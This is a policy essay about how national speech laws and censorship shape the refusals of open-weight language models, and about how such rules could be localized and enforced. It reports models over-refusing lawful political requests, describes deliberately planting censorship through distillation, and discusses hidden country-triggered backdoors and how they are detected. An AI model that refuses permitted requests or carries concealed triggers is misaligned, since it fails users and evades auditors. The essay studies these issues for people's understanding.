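
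Three explanations remain, and the experiment doesn't show which is right. Developers who are unsure what the regulator will punish may make their models refuse too much. Training against other kinds of harm may have made the models more likely to refuse anything that looks sensitive. Or the models may have learned the pattern from their training text. The law is a direct cause only in the first case, and even then the developer chose how far beyond the law to go.

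The broad comparison between the two countries' models is also less reliable than it looks. Liu and colleagues found that the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but with only eight models, a result that large could easily have arisen by chance. The difference disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

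### Foreign rules without a foreign lawmaker

The American models in that study refused 22.9% of requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere. Chinese law doesn't bind OpenAI or Anthropic when they train a model in California, so the difference must have another cause.

The Oversight Board found something similar in a larger group of countries. It collected 13,524 responses from ten models to seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places. In five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), the authorities actively enforce laws against criticising those in power. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely use them. The models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive group and 14% of those about the permissive group.

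The models treated the two groups alike on some requests. They declined to give a yes-or-no opinion about a government 41% of the time for each group, and they refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, wherever the target was. The gap for flyers and limericks is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the Board tested only ten places. The Board estimates that the odds of a refusal were about nine times as high for the restrictive group, with a plausible range of about three to 27 times.

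The report gives separate figures for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Developer's country | Refused, permissive group | Refused, restrictive group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open-weight) | United States | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open-weight) | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | China | 4% | 30% |
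| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

Much of the variation in the gap must come from developers' own choices or accidents of training, rather than from the law of their home country. Gaps among the American models range from zero to the widest in the table. Google trained both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash under the same law, yet the gap is 29 percentage points for Pro and zero for Flash.

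The law of the country named in the request doesn't fully explain which requests models refuse either. Turkey punishes insults to its president, yet Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro wrote every flyer the Board requested about President Erdoğan. Taiwan protects political criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have learned that Taiwan is a sensitive subject but not whose law makes it one.

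Another possible explanation is the wording of the requests. Each request for a flyer opened with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, so the request about the Thai king described a protest in Thailand. Nothing in it indicated that it came from Australia, and the user might have been in Bangkok and at risk of prison. The result therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to a user who said she was in Brisbane.

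Some of the Board's other results fit this explanation. Most models refused flyers more often than limericks, which are less likely to get someone arrested at a demonstration. The Board also looked at the reasoning behind 232 answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive group. In 57% of them the model mentioned risk, compared with 12% of similar answers about the permissive group. A model's stated reasoning is not a reliable guide to what caused its answer, but developers do train models to avoid putting people in danger. If that training is the cause, Thai law still influences the answer by creating the danger, even though nobody decided to apply it.

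In all five countries with restrictive speech laws, protest can also be dangerous, and the press is less free to publish criticism that a model could learn from. With only five countries in each group, the Board's test can't separate these influences from the law itself, and the Board says it can't determine the cause.

### The influence of state media

Research on state media by Waight and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026 and cited by Liu and colleagues, suggests one way a government can influence models made by companies it doesn't regulate. Text from its state media enters the models' training data and can make their answers more favourable to that government. A developer in California that collects a large amount of Chinese text from the internet will collect some Chinese state media, without any contact with the Chinese government.

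Censorship also removes text that models could have learned from. Pan and Xu point out that decades of deletions have left little about protests and other collective action in the Chinese-language material used to train models. Developers can filter out state newspapers they recognise, but they can't easily replace posts that censors deleted years ago.

This would explain why a model is more favourable to a government in that government's language. It explains Llama 4 Maverick's refusals less convincingly, because they were in English and concerned a king whom foreign newspapers have often criticised. Training on state media affects what a model says about a leader, whereas a refusal to say anything usually comes from post-training. Pretraining and post-training could both contribute if a model learned from ordinary news reports that criticising the Thai king is a crime and then learned in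 post-training to avoid helping with crimes.

The Board's results and the research on state media both suggest that a country's speech rules can enter a model even when its developer is not legally bound by them. The cause makes little difference to the organiser in Brisbane, but it affects how the problem can be fixed. A rule about which country's law developers should follow will not remove restrictions they adopted unknowingly, which they can find only by testing for them.

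### What distilled models inherit

People often make new models from published ones, and the restrictions do not always carry over. In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, on answers written by another. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six published models by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 examples.

Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions, all of which R1 had censored, to all six distilled models. Each model censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of them, or about 15 to 30 questions. Most of these were about Tiananmen Square. The researchers were looking for refusals and stock answers, so they could have missed a milder slant, but R1's most obvious restrictions had almost disappeared from the distilled models.

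The researchers then tried to transfer the censorship on purpose. They added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had designed to teach reasoning, and trained a small Qwen model on the combined set. With 30 censored answers added, the model censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten added, it censored 82%. When they replaced each of those ten answers with the same refusal, the figure rose to 98.5%, presumably because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

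The content of the examples probably explains the difference between the two results. A distilled model learns from the answers it sees, and worked solutions to equations don't mention Taiwan. In the experiment, thirty censored answers made up about 3% of the training examples. The same share of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would have been more than 23,000, and the behaviour of the six models suggests DeepSeek included far fewer. The researchers think a few censored answers may have been included by accident, which would explain the few refusals about Tiananmen Square.

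A model made by retraining R1 itself, by contrast, starts with R1's weights and keeps whatever the retraining doesn't change. This may be why NurAI, a Malaysian assistant built on DeepSeek's V3, could apparently still fall back on DeepSeek's answers. A host considering a derivative model should therefore ask which models its starting weights and training examples came from. A distilled model based on Qwen could have picked up restrictions from Qwen even if it learned none from R1.

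The experiment also shows how easily a restriction could get into a model unnoticed. The 30 censored answers were all about Taiwan, but they made the small model more likely to censor other Chinese political subjects too. Its scores on standard tests barely suffered. It solved 81.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 84.6% when trained without the censored answers, and it did slightly better with them on a set of difficult science questions. A company that distilled a model for engineering work and tested only its mathematics and science would have had no reason to suspect the censorship.

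## Whether one model can follow different laws in different places

A published model could follow Thai law in Bangkok without applying it in Brisbane if it were given a jurisdiction label that specifies which country's rules to use. The label is usually a line in the system prompt, such as "The user is in Australia". The aim is for the model to refuse a shared core of requests everywhere, and to refuse other requests only if the labelled country's law forbids them.

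### What a label could save

In the earlier invented example, five countries each forbid a different 2% of requests, and a strictest-rule policy wrongly refuses 8% of all requests. Suppose instead that the model gets a label for the user's country that is right 90% of the time, and applies the labelled country's law perfectly. When the label is wrong, the model answers the 2% of requests that the user's country forbids and refuses the 2% that only the labelled country forbids. Because the label is wrong a tenth of the time, the model wrongly answers 0.2% of all requests and wrongly refuses another 0.2%.

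The label therefore cuts wrongful refusals from 8% to 0.2%, but it introduces wrongful answers, also at 0.2%, which the strictest-rule policy avoids. If one wrongful answer is as bad as *k* wrongful refusals, the label does better when 0.2*k* + 0.2 is less than 8, or when *k* is below 39. For *n* countries and a label that is right with probability *p*, the threshold is (*n* − 1)/(1 − *p*) − 1, and it doesn't depend on how much each country forbids. With 20 countries it rises to 189. A developer whose staff could go to prison over a single illegal answer might still prefer the strictest-rule policy.

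These figures are optimistic. Tests show that models are far from applying national law perfectly. Wrong labels also stop being random once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model writes the label.

### Putting the rules in the prompt

The cheapest method is to state the local rules in the system prompt and rely on the model to follow them. A host can write the rules out, or it can name only the country, which requires the model to recall that country's law from its training.

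In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow different sets of written safety rules. They generated many such sets, paired each with requests and with better and worse answers, and trained the model to prefer the better ones. The trained model could also follow rules it had not seen before. In one test, the rules came from an imaginary publisher that served Arab and Islamic regions and did not allow alcohol in its books. Asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the model followed the rule and wrote about a woman who served juice, coffee and tea. But it also said that alcohol is prohibited in those regions, although it is legal in Lebanon and Egypt.

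Their scoring adds points for helpful answers that follow the rules, subtracts points for helpful answers that break them, and gives none for refusals. Without the special training, prompts did little good. GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 0.281 to 0.251 when the researchers added instructions, and to 0.222 when they also added five worked examples. Ko found that four sentences could reverse an uncensored model's position on Taiwan, but telling a model which side to take on one subject is much easier than getting it to follow a page of rules with exceptions. For example, one test policy, for a games company, allowed blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs.

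*SafeWorld* (Yin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 2,342 queries based on the laws and customs of 50 countries. Depending on the query, a model should point out that something breaks a local rule, cover several countries if the user hasn't named one, decline to answer, or simply help. GPT-4-turbo chose the expected kind of response 28.5% of the time, compared with 25% for picking one of the four at random. A general instruction to consider regional differences did not help (27.7%), and supplying the correct local rule raised the figure to only 33.2%. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task reached 47.3%.

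These models are old, and the test is an imperfect measure of legal compliance. About half the queries concern customs, such as the offence that giving someone a green hat can cause in China. Models are also supposed to decline some queries that compare two countries' laws, so a thoughtful comparison can count as a failure. Still, supplying the right rule improved results only slightly, which suggests that ignorance of the law was not the main problem.

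Newer models have learned more law but can still attribute it to the wrong country. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,149 questions about the same situations under Chinese, Californian and German law. When a 16-year-old buys an online membership, for instance, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval in China and Germany, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. Models could often choose the right combination of conclusions from a list, yet fail when they had to match each conclusion to its country. A jurisdiction label works only if the model can do this matching. The researchers removed questions on which three leading models disagreed, so the remaining ones were probably easier than average.

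None of the five areas of law in that test is specifically about speech. *SafeLawBench* (2025), which bases its safety questions mainly on the law of mainland China and Hong Kong, calls worldwide coverage a considerable challenge. A developer who wanted to know how well a model applies Thai, Turkish and Indian speech law would therefore have to write most of the test.

A model trained this way can still follow written rules after people download it, but the rules themselves stay with the host. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues designed their method for a hosted service, where the provider reviews each customer's rules and never gives end users direct access to the adjustable model, because they could write harmful rules for it. Publishing the weights gives everyone that access.

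### Making a version for each country

A developer could instead train a separate version for each country. It could publish each version as a complete model or as an adapter, a small file of additional weights that people load on top of a shared model. A host in Bangkok, for example, would load the Thai adapter.

Published tests of adapters for national speech laws are hard to find, so the evidence comes from similar work. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter that researchers adapted to the language and culture of Taiwan, using limited data and computing power. The filter wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless texts, compared with 3.9% for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Unlike a filter, which only has to sort texts into safe and unsafe, a chatbot also has to write a good answer.

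*PolicyAlign* (2026) suggests a way to reduce the cost of writing training examples. A model that has been given a written policy first answers requests, and a second model then learns to give similar answers without seeing the policy. In principle, a developer could use each country's rules as the policy and train a separate version for each country.

Testing would still be expensive. A developer that publishes a model in four sizes for 50 countries would have to check 200 combinations, and check them again after each new release. Mistakes in the written policy would also end up in the weights, where a host can't see them.

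Restrictions built into separate versions of a model are more likely to remain after download than rules in a prompt, because they are part of the file. But the user in Bangkok can download the Australian version, or, if the restrictions come as adapters, run the shared model without one. A careless host in Brisbane could also choose the wrong file and reproduce the original problem.

### A classifier that reads local rules

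A third method leaves the main model unchanged and uses a second model to check its answers. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden, so they must be retrained when the rules change. With the two open-weight classifiers that OpenAI released in October 2025, the host instead supplies a written policy along with the text to be checked, and the classifier returns a decision with its reasoning (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The host can change the policy at any time without retraining either model.

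This would suit a company with customers in several countries, which could keep a page of rules for each and send the classifier the right one. The task is difficult, however. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the larger model, given several policies at once, classified a text correctly under all of them 46.3% of the time. The much larger general model gpt-5-thinking did so 43.2% of the time. OpenAI adds that a conventional classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, and that the new models take a lot of time and computing power. In some of its own launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

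*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested such classifiers on policies that more closely resemble statutes. Each model read a conversation and a policy and had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The easiest policies contained only independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest were rewritten entirely in invented legal concepts to imitate rules that appear after a model's training. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

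| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Requiring an exact list is a strict test, because the average conversation broke about six rules and one mistake made the whole answer wrong. A host that only has to decide whether to block a text would see fewer errors. The sharp drop in the second row is still worrying, because speech laws have many exceptions. For example, a classifier that misses the teaching exemption in Germany's ban on Holocaust denial will block a history teacher. Even with independent rules, models sometimes reacted to a keyword and mistook a claim the speaker was quoting or rejecting for the speaker's own.

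Checking one rule at a time helps a lot, although the host has to run the classifier once for every rule. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026) supports the same approach for section 130 of the German criminal code, on incitement to hatred. Models that received only a prompt caught nearly every possible violation but also flagged many lawful posts. The researchers got better results by turning the statute into a fixed series of steps. They attribute the over-flagging to training data that teaches models to recognise offensive language, which is much more common than illegal language. In one German dataset, labels for toxic posts outnumbered labels for illegal ones by about nine to one.

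The line between criticism and insult is no easier to draw, and it decides whether an abusive leaflet about the king would be lawful in Germany. A 2026 competition asked researchers to build systems that identify posts amounting to insult or defamation under German law. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), one of the entries, gave a model the relevant legal information and examples. It acknowledges that current systems only partly meet the thresholds in national law.

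More local training data could help. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) drew up rules from 17 regulatory documents in 13 jurisdictions and trained a classifier on examples written in the local languages. The classifier did better than 11 others on the paper's own test, as expected of a model trained on the same kind of data. Native speakers who checked samples agreed with the official labels only 81.6% of the time, so no classifier can be expected to find an obvious line between what is allowed and what isn't.

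Hosts of open-weight models can use this method, since anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and a page of Thai or German rules. But it is part of the serving layer and works only while the host chooses to run it.

### A filter shipped with the weights

The developer could also supply the filter and keep it up to date. EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre planned to do this for Apertus, the Swiss model they released in 2025. *Apertus*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, quotes the original use policy, in which the developers promised to publish a regularly updated file of hash values based on people's requests to have their personal data deleted. A hash value is a short code calculated from a piece of text. A host can calculate the codes for a model's answer and block any text whose code is in the file, so the file doesn't have to list people's names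 openly. The policy advised users to download a new file every six months.

The developers do not seem to have released the filter. The model's information page, swiss-ai's *Apertus 70B 2509*, says "Currently no output filter is provided" and tells users to keep checking for one. The page for the newer version, swiss-ai's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, repeats that sentence but omits the promise of a file. The developers now apply deletion requests to their training data, publish new weights at least twice a year, and strongly advise users to replace their copies every six months.

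Even a working filter of this kind would do little to help a model comply with most speech laws. A hash can match a name or a telephone number, which has a fixed form, but criticism of a king can be worded in endless ways. The method would work better for a court order to remove a particular text, such as the post about the Austrian politician that Facebook had to take down.

This approach also depends on people installing the filter. A contributor to the forum discussion points out that someone who accepts the Apertus use policy can pass on the unmodified model under its open-source licence, and the recipients do not have to accept the policy. They might never learn that they were supposed to look for a filter.

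| Method | Main cost | Where it fails | What survives downloading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | One round of special training, then written rules for each country | Complicated rules; law attached to the wrong country | The ability to follow rules, but not the rules |
| Separate versions or adapters | Training and testing for every country | Wrong file chosen; errors hidden in the weights | The restriction, in whichever file people choose |
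| Classifier that reads a policy | Extra computing for every answer | Exceptions, conditions and new legal concepts | The classifier, if the host runs it |
| Shipped filter | Regular updates | Anything without a fixed wording | The filter, if the host installs and updates it |

### OpenAI's rules for local versions

Companies that host their own models have more control over them. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out what the company will and won't change for individual countries. At the time, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that used the local curriculum.

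Wherever its models are used, OpenAI will not allow them to enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or to be used for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it also promises that localisation may change the language or tone of an answer, but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT will state what kind of information is missing and why, and it will also identify anything added.

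On the same day, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was developing a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates with the technology group G42. OpenAI officials said it was for the country's government. People familiar with the project expected it to use the local Arabic dialect and possibly restrict some content, and one said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI would make it through post-training, since training a new model from scratch would cost too much. The general version of ChatGPT would remain available in the country, with notices where Emirati law blocked an answer.

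The two accounts are compatible only because the promises about facts and omissions are limited to products that OpenAI itself offers to consumers, and a version made for a government may not be such a product. The limits on persecution and manipulation would still apply to that version.

Most of these promises also depend on hosting, which lets OpenAI add notices to answers and close the accounts of people who misuse its models. If OpenAI published the same model's weights, unaltered copies would keep the trained refusals and the training on factual balance, but a host could change the balance with a system prompt and remove the notices. OpenAI's use policy for its open-weight model gpt-oss is much shorter. In it, OpenAI asks users "to comply with all applicable law", according to the *Apertus* discussion. That leaves local rules to the people who run the model, as the fourth view recommends.

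### When users choose their own label

The calculation at the start of this section treated wrong labels as accidents that affect every request equally. That is reasonable for a hosted service that occasionally misjudges a visitor's location, but it makes no sense for a model on somebody's laptop. A user in Bangkok who wants the leaflet can write "The user is in Australia" in the system prompt, and she is most likely to do so when the true label would lead to a refusal.

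The next table extends the invented five-country example. In the third case, the model also makes mistakes in applying the law, refusing only 90% of what the labelled country forbids and wrongly refusing 1% of what that country allows. In the last case, the model applies the law perfectly, but everyone who wants a forbidden answer picks a country that allows it.

| Invented case | Wrongly answered | Wrongly refused |
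|---|---|---|
| Strictest-rule policy | 0% | 8% |
| Label right 90% of the time, law applied perfectly | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Label right 90% of the time, law applied imperfectly | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Users choose the label that suits them | 2% | 0% |

The third case shows that a small error rate on lawful requests matters more than a wrong label, because people make many more lawful requests. Even so, the user loses far less than under the strictest-rule policy.

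In the last case the model answers everything the five countries forbid, so the label restrains only people who accept it. Removing a restriction from the weights takes some skill and computing power, while changing a label takes one sentence. Whether this is a failure depends on one's view. Supporters of local law lose the protection they wanted. Supporters of the human rights standard may be pleased that the user in Bangkok can get her leaflet. Those who would leave restrictions to the deployer never expected the weights to restrain someone who runs them at home.

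Companies are less likely to lie about where their customers are, since they have to answer to their own regulators. A German host might make the opposite mistake and label every customer as being in its strictest market, which would bring back the strictest-rule policy.

### Why language is a poor substitute

Without a label, the model has to infer the country, and the language of the request is the most obvious clue. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested how far models rely on language. They wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, on subjects such as unemployment insurance and legal protections for free expression, and gave them to seven American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. A bilingual reader recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers was based on.

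When the system prompt told the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers to English prompts assumed American rules, and 53.3% of the answers to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. Without that instruction, many answers stayed general or compared several countries, but the prompt's language still shifted every model's answers in the same direction. The researchers ran three of the seven models from downloaded weights on their own computers, so a company's hidden instructions can't explain the pattern in those three.

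If a model chose which country's rules to follow by the user's language, an English speaker in Brisbane would probably get American rules and a Chinese speaker would often get China's. This would add to an existing difference, since models already censor political subjects more heavily in some languages than in others. A Thai student in Melbourne who wrote in her first language could be refused an answer that Australian law allows.

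Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is when the answer depends on location, or state which country it has assumed. That works well for a question about tax. But asking for someone's location before writing a protest leaflet would alarm the people who have most reason to be careful, and the model could not check their reply.

### Laws that change after training

Downloaded weights don't change when the law does, so a label that names only a country leads the model to apply that country's law as it stood in the training text. Written rules in a prompt or a classifier's policy avoid this, because the host can replace them on the day the law changes. The SafePyramid test's results for unfamiliar concepts suggest that models may apply new rules less reliably than rules in their training data, although a real amendment would rarely be as unfamiliar as an invented legal system.

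Separate versions and adapters can go out of date when the law changes, just as any other weights can. The Apertus developers plan to release new weights every six months, which is a serious attempt to deal with this, but if a law changes at a random point between releases, the next one is three months away on average. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) explains that when a website's owner opts out of AI training, the developers also remove copies of its pages that they collected in earlier years. This affects the next model they train, but models already downloaded keep whatever they learned from those pages.

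### Hidden country triggers

A model that changes its answers according to a label is also harder to inspect. Suppose a German host tests a model with the label "Germany" and finds no political slant. The same weights might give slanted answers with the label "Taiwan", which the host would have no reason to try. A developer could also train the model to react to something less visible than a label, such as a city name, a currency or a language. Researchers call such a hidden cue a trigger, and the behaviour it sets off a backdoor.

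An auditor can test every declared country label. Running Nous Research's 803 political prompts under 200 labels would produce 160,600 answers, which another model could grade. But no list of prompts can cover every undeclared cue, so an auditor may never happen to use the one that changes the model's answers.

Reading the weights is not yet a dependable alternative. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave language models a one-page summary of how an update had changed a model's weights, and asked whether the update did anything beyond its stated purpose. It warned them that "the evidence cannot show under what condition a behaviour occurs". A reviewer with only that summary might notice that a model had learned a new way to discuss Taiwan, but could not tell which users would see it.

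*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It recovered trigger words such as "lantern" and "circuit" from the weights of a small model with 360 million parameters. Deleting the recovered word from the prompt reduced the backdoor's average success rate across six designs from 100% to 5%. Editing the weights reduced it only to 10%, but that correction stays in the model when someone shares it.

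A country trigger would probably be harder to find and remove. The popular open-weight models are many times larger, and dozens of small clues can reveal a user's country, rather than one odd word. A host also can't delete the word "Thailand" from a request about Thailand without changing the request. If the developer has openly trained the model to treat countries differently, an auditor who finds a difference must work out whether it reflects that country's law or something the developer did not disclose.

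## Which governments can enforce their law against published weights

A government may have a good legal claim over a model's developer but no way to enforce it. Suppose a Thai court fined the Chinese developer in the Brisbane example because its model had written a leaflet about the king. The court could seize any money the company kept in Thailand, and the police could arrest any employee who lived there. If the company had no money or employees there, Thailand would have to ask a Chinese court to collect the fine, and courts seldom collect fines for foreign governments.

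Enforcement depends on where the people, money and computers are. Before release, the developer has all three. Afterwards, a government has to look for the repositories that offer the weights, the companies that run them and the businesses that build products on them. It can enforce its law only against those that are within its borders or have assets or business there.

### The French order against Yahoo

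In 2000, people were selling Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site, which users in France could open. Displaying such objects in public is an offence in France. LICRA, a French group that campaigns against racism and antisemitism, and the Union of Jewish Students of France sued Yahoo in Paris. In May the court ordered Yahoo to block users in France from the auctions.

Yahoo objected that it couldn't tell where its visitors were. Three experts advised the court that Yahoo could identify about 70% of French users from their internet addresses, and about 90% if it also asked people to declare their nationality. In November the court confirmed its order and gave Yahoo three months to comply, after which the company would owe 100,000 francs a day (about $13,000 at the time).

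Yahoo then asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable in the United States. The judge did so in 2001, holding that enforcement would violate the First Amendment. The French groups appealed, and in 2006 11 appeal judges dismissed Yahoo's case by six votes to five. Three of the six thought the California court had no power over the French groups. The other three thought the dispute wasn't ready for a decision, partly because the groups had never tried to collect the money in America. The appeal court therefore never settled whether an American court could enforce the French order.

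Yahoo had already banned most Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001, though it denied that the French order was the reason. A company with customers and a subsidiary in France may obey a French court even if no American court would make it pay.

The Paris court relied on Yahoo's ability to treat French visitors differently, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded its weights. A similar order could make a developer block French visitors from its download page, but it wouldn't affect copies already in France.

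### 4chan and the British regulator

A dispute between the American message board 4chan and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, has raised the same question. The UK's Online Safety Act requires websites with British users to deal with illegal content and keep children away from pornography, wherever the sites are based. In 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content and for its worldwide revenue, but 4chan did not supply them.

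Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October and added daily penalties that reached £6,000, according to Curcio's *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (2026). In March 2026, Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000, most of it for failing to check users' ages.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in Washington. They sought a declaration that the British Act was in effect unenforceable against them, according to Inside Global Tech's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Ask Federal US Court to Declare Unenforceability* (2025). Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom, as part of a foreign state, is generally immune from lawsuits in America. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". He did not decide whether the fines violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could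 collect them in the United States.

He did give some hints about collection, which Byrne (2026) quotes at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. The forums have no staff or equipment abroad, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to make them pay. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution, and they don't have to enforce foreign penalties in any case. His remarks are not binding, and Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, has an interest in emphasizing them.

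On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts obstructed it, Ofcom might at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover its fines. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines Ofcom had imposed under the Act. Four of the sites had blocked visitors from the UK, and three were still running unchanged.

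Byrne calls this a defeat for Ofcom, which is fair when it comes to collecting money from 4chan. But a site that blocks British visitors has given Ofcom much of what it wanted, since the Act is meant to protect people in Britain. By Byrne's count, Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four refused, so most companies apparently cooperate without a court forcing them to.

Ofcom can also act within the UK. The law firm Burges Salmon lists Ofcom's options in *4chan challenges Ofcom's jurisdiction under the UK's Online Safety Act*: court orders that make British internet providers block a site, removal of the site from search results, and limits on its payment services. Byrne expects people to get around a block with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country.

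All these measures depend on users returning to the site, which people who have downloaded a model don't need to do. The Act also may not cover a developer that only publishes a file, because it regulates online services.

### American bills against foreign speech orders

The SPEECH Act of 2010 already prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet First Amendment standards. A bill now before Congress, the GRANITE Act, would extend this protection to other foreign restrictions on speech. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026), a supportive account from a think tank, explains that the bill would prevent federal and state courts from enforcing foreign judgments, fines, orders or demands based on a censorship law.

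The GRANITE Act would also remove the immunity that defeated 4chan. An American subject to such an order could sue the foreign regulator in federal court, but could win only a declaration that the order was unenforceable, not money. Both houses of Congress have versions of the bill (H.R. 10174 and S. 5478), and a rival proposal, the HOMEFRONT Act, would also remove regulators' immunity. The bill was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when Inserra (2026) argued for it in *The GRANITE Act* on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute.

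Wyoming has tried to pass a stronger version. Its bill would have let residents claim $1 million for each violation, or 10% of the defendant's American revenue. The state's House of Representatives passed the bill by 46 votes to 12 in February 2026, but the full Senate never considered it (Wyoming Legislature, *Wyoming GRANITE Act*, 2026). According to Byrne's *The Diet GRANITE Act* (2026), supporters then removed the right to sue foreign states and offered the shorter text to legislators in New Hampshire too.

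A committee of the Wyoming Legislature has been working on a similar draft for 2027, *Protected expression-limits on foreign judgments* (2026), but has not yet approved it for introduction. The draft would also stop state officials from helping with foreign investigations or extradition requests in which protected speech is a substantial factor. The legislature's staff note that this could leave individual employees to do a difficult constitutional analysis.

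These measures would mainly help small developers. An American company that publishes weights and owns nothing abroad is in much the same position as 4chan. A large company is more exposed because European authorities could still collect from its European subsidiaries, as Alexandersson (2026) points out in *GRANITE ACT*, a post on a Swedish internet freedom site. The federal bill also wouldn't stop a company from changing its worldwide rules to keep its European business, which could mean training a foreign restriction into every copy of its weights.

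The federal bill's definition of a censorship law could lead to disputes over AI rules that have little to do with censorship. It includes laws compelling disclosures that would chill expression and conflict with the First Amendment. An American developer fined under the EU's AI Act for not publishing a summary of its training content might try to use this clause, although a court could easily decide that such a summary doesn't chill anyone's speech.

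None of this would help the organiser in Brisbane if a Chinese developer had trained its model to refuse. American bills can stop American courts from collecting foreign fines, but the Chinese government can influence a company in Hangzhou without an American court.

### Why Beijing could stop open releases and has not

The developer's home government can act before the weights are published. Webster infers in his August 2026 analysis that Chinese officials didn't consider the risks of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 unacceptable, since they could have stopped the release but allowed it.

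He thinks open releases also benefit China. They have put Chinese technology into products around the world, helped start-ups attract investors and staff, and challenged American companies' prices. China's developers are short of advanced chips, so they also benefit when other companies can run their models for customers.

Webster considers several risks that might change the government's mind, including cyberattacks on China itself. An analysis by the American and British governments found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits, though the leading Chinese models were well behind the American ones in offensive ability. But China was already vulnerable to skilled foreign hackers, and an attacker still needs expertise and computing power to make much use of a better model. Somebody could also use a model to help make a biological weapon. If that worried officials,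 they could require safer training data or stronger refusals and still allow publication.

The Chinese government may also think it has time to act. Webster cites a common view in Silicon Valley that the leading Chinese open models are about six months behind the best American ones. If so, American companies would probably encounter any new danger first, and Beijing could stop the next Chinese release.

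Others expect restrictions sooner. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), thinks China may decide that models with such cyber and biological risks are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. He believes the United States has decided this. Webster bases his explanations partly on conversations with Chinese and foreign experts, so they are informed guesses about what officials think. In October, two months after his article, China introduced a registration requirement that gives officials a formal opportunity to act before a release.

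Once copies have spread, Beijing can still punish the developer or make it close its download page, and it might keep a little influence through the developer's contracts. Webster reports that Alibaba and Moonshot have sought a share of revenue from outside companies that run their models. A developer could threaten to end such an agreement if a foreign host removed a restriction, although no developer is known to have done so.

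### American export controls

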